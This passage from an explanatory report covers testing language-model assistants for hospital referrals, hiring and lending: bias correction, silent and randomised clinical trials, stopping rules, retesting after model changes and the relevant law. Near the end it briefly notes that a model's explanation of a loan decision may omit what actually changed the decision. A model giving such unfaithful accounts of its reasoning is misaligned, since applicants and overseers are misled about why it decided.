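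This correction kept the gaps below 2.5 percentage points in every scenario and usually below 1. Encouragingly, it also worked on real résumés with realistic prompts, although the researchers had found the directions using invented scenarios. It lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. The experiments covered only two races and two genders, and the prompts mostly lacked detailed job descriptions.

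Huang and colleagues used a cruder version on cognitive biases, subtracting a "bias direction" from the model's representations, which reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. Llama lost less than one point on average across 25 other tests, but Qwen lost 19 points when the researchers corrected its judgement biases. Subtracting random directions also reduced bias, and the chosen directions did only 1.6% better. Much of the reduction may therefore come from disturbing the model, which makes this result much weaker evidence for internal correction than the hiring experiment.

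A hospital that rents a commercial model over the internet usually can't use either method. Even if it has access to the weights, it should hesitate to erase information about a patient's sex from a medical model, for the same reason it should hesitate to delete that information from the letter.

### Why a correction needs a full retest

A correction changes the assistant, so the old test results no longer describe it. An instruction that reduces framing effects may worsen another bias, and a change to the model's internals may make it less competent. Yamin and colleagues found that supplying a probability makes decisions more consistent but also changes the costs they imply. The hospital therefore has to run all five tests again, including those the assistant passed the first time.

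The hospital also needs new letters for the final run. If it tries many corrections on the same letters, a useless one may seem to work by chance, as can happen when making many comparisons. The hospital can use the old letters to choose a correction, but a fair estimate of its effect has to come from letters that weren't used to make that choice.

### A silent trial

Live letters may arrive late, incomplete or in an unexpected format, so testing on stored letters can't show whether the assistant will work on them. The hospital can check this with a silent trial, in which it runs the finished system on live cases without showing the output to the people who decide. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for such trials in pathology, cites a review that found 75 silent trials in 16 countries.

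A live test can show whether earlier results hold up even if it isn't silent. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An older program calculates each patient's risk from data such as vital signs and laboratory results. When the risk is near the alarm threshold, a language model searches the clinical notes for signs of sepsis or of conditions that resemble it.

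The researchers deployed the system in two emergency departments in California and analysed 754 patient visits. It detected 70.8% of sepsis cases, compared with 72.1% in the earlier test on stored records. In the live test, 58.2% of its alarms were correct, compared with 25.1% for the older program alone, which detected the same share of cases. This is good evidence that the language model reduced false alarms. It is less certain that detection held up on live data, because only 139 patients had sepsis and the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 78%. The researchers also set the system up to alert nurses, whose response could have affected which patients went on to develop sepsis, a complication that a silent trial avoids.

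A silent trial can also reveal faults in the hospital's own documents. In *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)*, Ke, Jin and colleagues (2024) supplied a version of Claude with 35 local protocols on preparing patients for surgery. Five nurses and five junior doctors at a Singapore hospital made their decisions as usual and asked the chatbot their questions only afterwards. It answered 78 of 80 questions correctly.

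In one case, the chatbot advised stopping the diabetes drug empagliflozin one day before surgery instead of three. The protocol gave the three-day rule for the whole drug family but named only a different drug as an example. The researchers added empagliflozin to the text, asked the question three more times and got the right answer each time. They then raised the chatbot's overall score, although they seem to have rerun only that question. A full rerun would have shown whether the new wording affected other answers.

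They also report that the chatbot's accuracy was significantly above 95%, but they counted three answers to each of the 80 questions as 240 separate cases. A chatbot with a true accuracy of exactly 95% would still score at least 78 out of 80 about 23% of the time.

A silent trial can't measure how people will use the advice. Two doctors judged that 95% of the PEACH answers would help staff decide better or faster. But in a later randomised trial, the chatbot did not significantly reduce overall documentation time, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*.

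### A trial with real users

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a large trial of a language model in ordinary clinics in Kenya between April and July 2025. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients after a three-year diploma, to work with or without GPT-4o. The model read their notes during each visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal with its advice.

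The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, emergency care and missed diagnoses. It occurred in 2.2% of patients with the model and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but chance could explain this. The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

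Reviewers rated the notes and treatment plans of officers with the model higher, which shows that better paperwork and better-looking decisions don't necessarily produce a measurable improvement in patients' health. One possible reason is that the officers often ignored good advice. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with a red signal and considered 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these cases, and the panel judged their response unjustified in 71.6%.

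The trial found no sign that the model harmed patients, but it was too small to rule out rare harms. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, an earlier review of a similar tool in 16 Kenyan clinics, physicians found harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 records, and 67 of these recommendations reached the final notes. In 118 records, the tool's advice led the clinician to remove a risk from the first draft of the notes. A hospital needs to count both the risks a tool introduces and the risks it helps remove, because either count alone would be misleading.

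### Limited release with stopping rules

If the trial goes well, the hospital can use the assistant in one clinic or for a small number of patients, with written rules for stopping. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, used such rules in Boston with AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched every conversation live and had to interrupt if there was immediate concern that someone would be harmed, if the conversation seriously distressed the patient, if the physician saw potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop.

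None of the 100 conversations met these criteria. By the rule of three from the last section, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. Evaluators who didn't know which plans came from AMIE rated its plans about as safe as those of the clinic's staff, but less practical and less cost-effective. The study excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health problems, and required patients to use a computer instead of a phone. The results therefore don't justify releasing AMIE to everyone who contacts the clinic.

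The Boston rules could stop a single conversation, but a hospital also needs a rule for stopping the whole release. Suppose it accepts serious errors in 1% of letters and decides to stop if it finds seven in the first 300. If the true rate is 1%, it has about a 3% chance of stopping unnecessarily. If the true rate is 3%, it will stop the release about 80% of the time. A limit below seven would catch a bad system more often but would also stop more good ones. The rule works only if somebody checks the patients the assistant did not refer, because missed illnesses would otherwise go uncounted.

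As a different safeguard, the Kenyan trial had an independent board that reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the trial. The board could consider dangers that a numerical rule didn't anticipate, so a hospital would do well to have both a board and a rule.

### Reaching a verdict

The hospital should compare the assistant with its current practice, using the same letters, costs and reference standard. An assistant that misses 8% of illnesses is an improvement if physicians now miss 12%, but worse if they miss 4%. The comparison should cover each group of patients, because an average improvement can still leave one group worse off. If physicians will work with the assistant, the comparison should also test them using it.

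A limit on acceptable harm, set before the test, determines how to interpret an uncertain result. In the Kenyan study, the plausible effects ranged from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. If the researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to two more failures per 1,000, they could have concluded that care with the model was acceptably close to ordinary care. They set no such limit, and they rightly don't claim that the two were equally safe.

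A limit must also apply to the right measure. *Nurse-Led Large Language Model Chatbot for Predicting and Preventing Complications* describes a planned trial in which a chatbot for heart surgery patients must score at least 80% before the main group of patients uses it. The score measures how easy the advice is to understand and act on, so dangerous advice could still score well. The team will revise the content until it passes, so the final score could partly reflect changes made to suit the test conversations.

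For the referral assistant, the decision could follow these rules:

| Test result | Decision |
|---|---|
| All results within the limits, and no worse than current practice | Begin the silent trial |
| Accurate probabilities but the wrong implied costs | Ask only for a probability, apply the hospital's threshold and retest |
| Too many errors, or too few cases, for one illness | Send letters about that illness to a physician |
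| Too many missed illnesses overall, with no correction that works | Reject the assistant |

Narrowing the permitted use is reasonable if the hospital can enforce it. If the assistant was tested only on adults, the software should automatically redirect letters about children, because a note in a manual won't stop a busy clinic from using the assistant for them. Narrowing can also be unfair. If the assistant speeds up referrals but works poorly for women, restricting it to men would leave women waiting longer.

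The physician in charge of referrals should sign for the reference standard, the cost ratio and the limits. Whoever ran the tests should sign for the results, and a hospital executive should sign to accept the remaining risk. The signed document should name the exact system, its permitted use and the person who can switch the assistant off. The supplier can provide evidence but shouldn't sign for the hospital, because it profits from approval and doesn't treat the patients.

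### When to test again

A newer model can have the opposite bias to the one it replaces. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to call applicants for a phone interview, using 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favoured Black-sounding names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no significant gap. If an employer had added two points to Black applicants' chances to offset GPT-3.5-turbo's bias, keeping that adjustment after switching to GPT-4o-mini would have made the newer model's bias worse.

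None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White-sounding names. The study included only one model from before 2024, so it is weak evidence of a general change between generations, but it clearly shows that a result for one model doesn't carry over to its successor. GPT-5.4-mini's lack of a gap may not be reliable either, because the researchers used a short, uniform prompt, and Karvonen and Marks found that gaps can appear when a prompt includes realistic detail.

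A new population is another reason to retest. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, Melissa McCradden, a co-author of the review of silent trials, warns that a tool that works in one hospital may fail in another. A tool can also start to fail within one hospital if a new clinic starts sending letters or the assistant begins to receive letters in another language. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists changes to prompts and to the documents a model consults as further reasons to retest. Another is a change in the hospital's own standard, for instance when a new guideline lowers the threshold for referral.

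The hospital should run the full set of tests after any of these changes. But a supplier may change a model without announcing it, as Facchini's repeated test of GPT-4.1 suggests. To check for this, the hospital can run the same 50 private letters through the assistant every week and investigate if more decisions change than noise would explain. This sample is large enough to signal a possible change, but too small to show that the assistant is still safe.

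### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act classifies systems for recruitment, credit scoring and emergency patient triage as high-risk, along with AI in many medical devices. Developers of these systems must manage risks, examine their data for bias, and test the systems against measures and thresholds set in advance. They must also complete a conformity assessment, which is a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements, and repeat it after a substantial change. Organisations that use the systems must follow the developer's instructions, monitor how the systems work and assign competent people to oversee them.

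These duties do not apply yet. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied to automated hiring tools since July 2023. An employer that relies heavily on such a tool must have an independent auditor test it within the year before its use, and must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The auditor compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, dividing each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio or require tests with matched pairs, so an employer can meet the audit requirement and still use a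 clearly biased tool.

Ordinary discrimination law still applies. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, which supplies screening software, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

In US medicine, the duty to test depends on whether software counts as a medical device. Federal law exempts some software that advises health professionals, if it doesn't analyse medical images and the professional can independently review the basis for its advice. An assistant that explains its recommendation to a physician might qualify for the exemption, but one that advises patients directly, or refers them without a physician, would not. Even authorisation as a device is limited evidence of benefit. HealthDay (2026) reports a study of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration,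 of which only three had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness.

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency set out the standard approach for banks in 2011, in guidance known as SR 11-7. Under that guidance, people who did not build a model should check its design, compare its predictions with outcomes and review it regularly. Regulators have since moved to relax their expectations, so a bank needs to check which guidance is current and whether it covers language models. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also bans discrimination in lending and entitles rejected applicants to the specific reasons for the decision. A lender can't safely copy those reasons from a language model's explanation, which may omit what changed the decision, as happened with the janitor's loan application in Arcuschin and colleagues' test.
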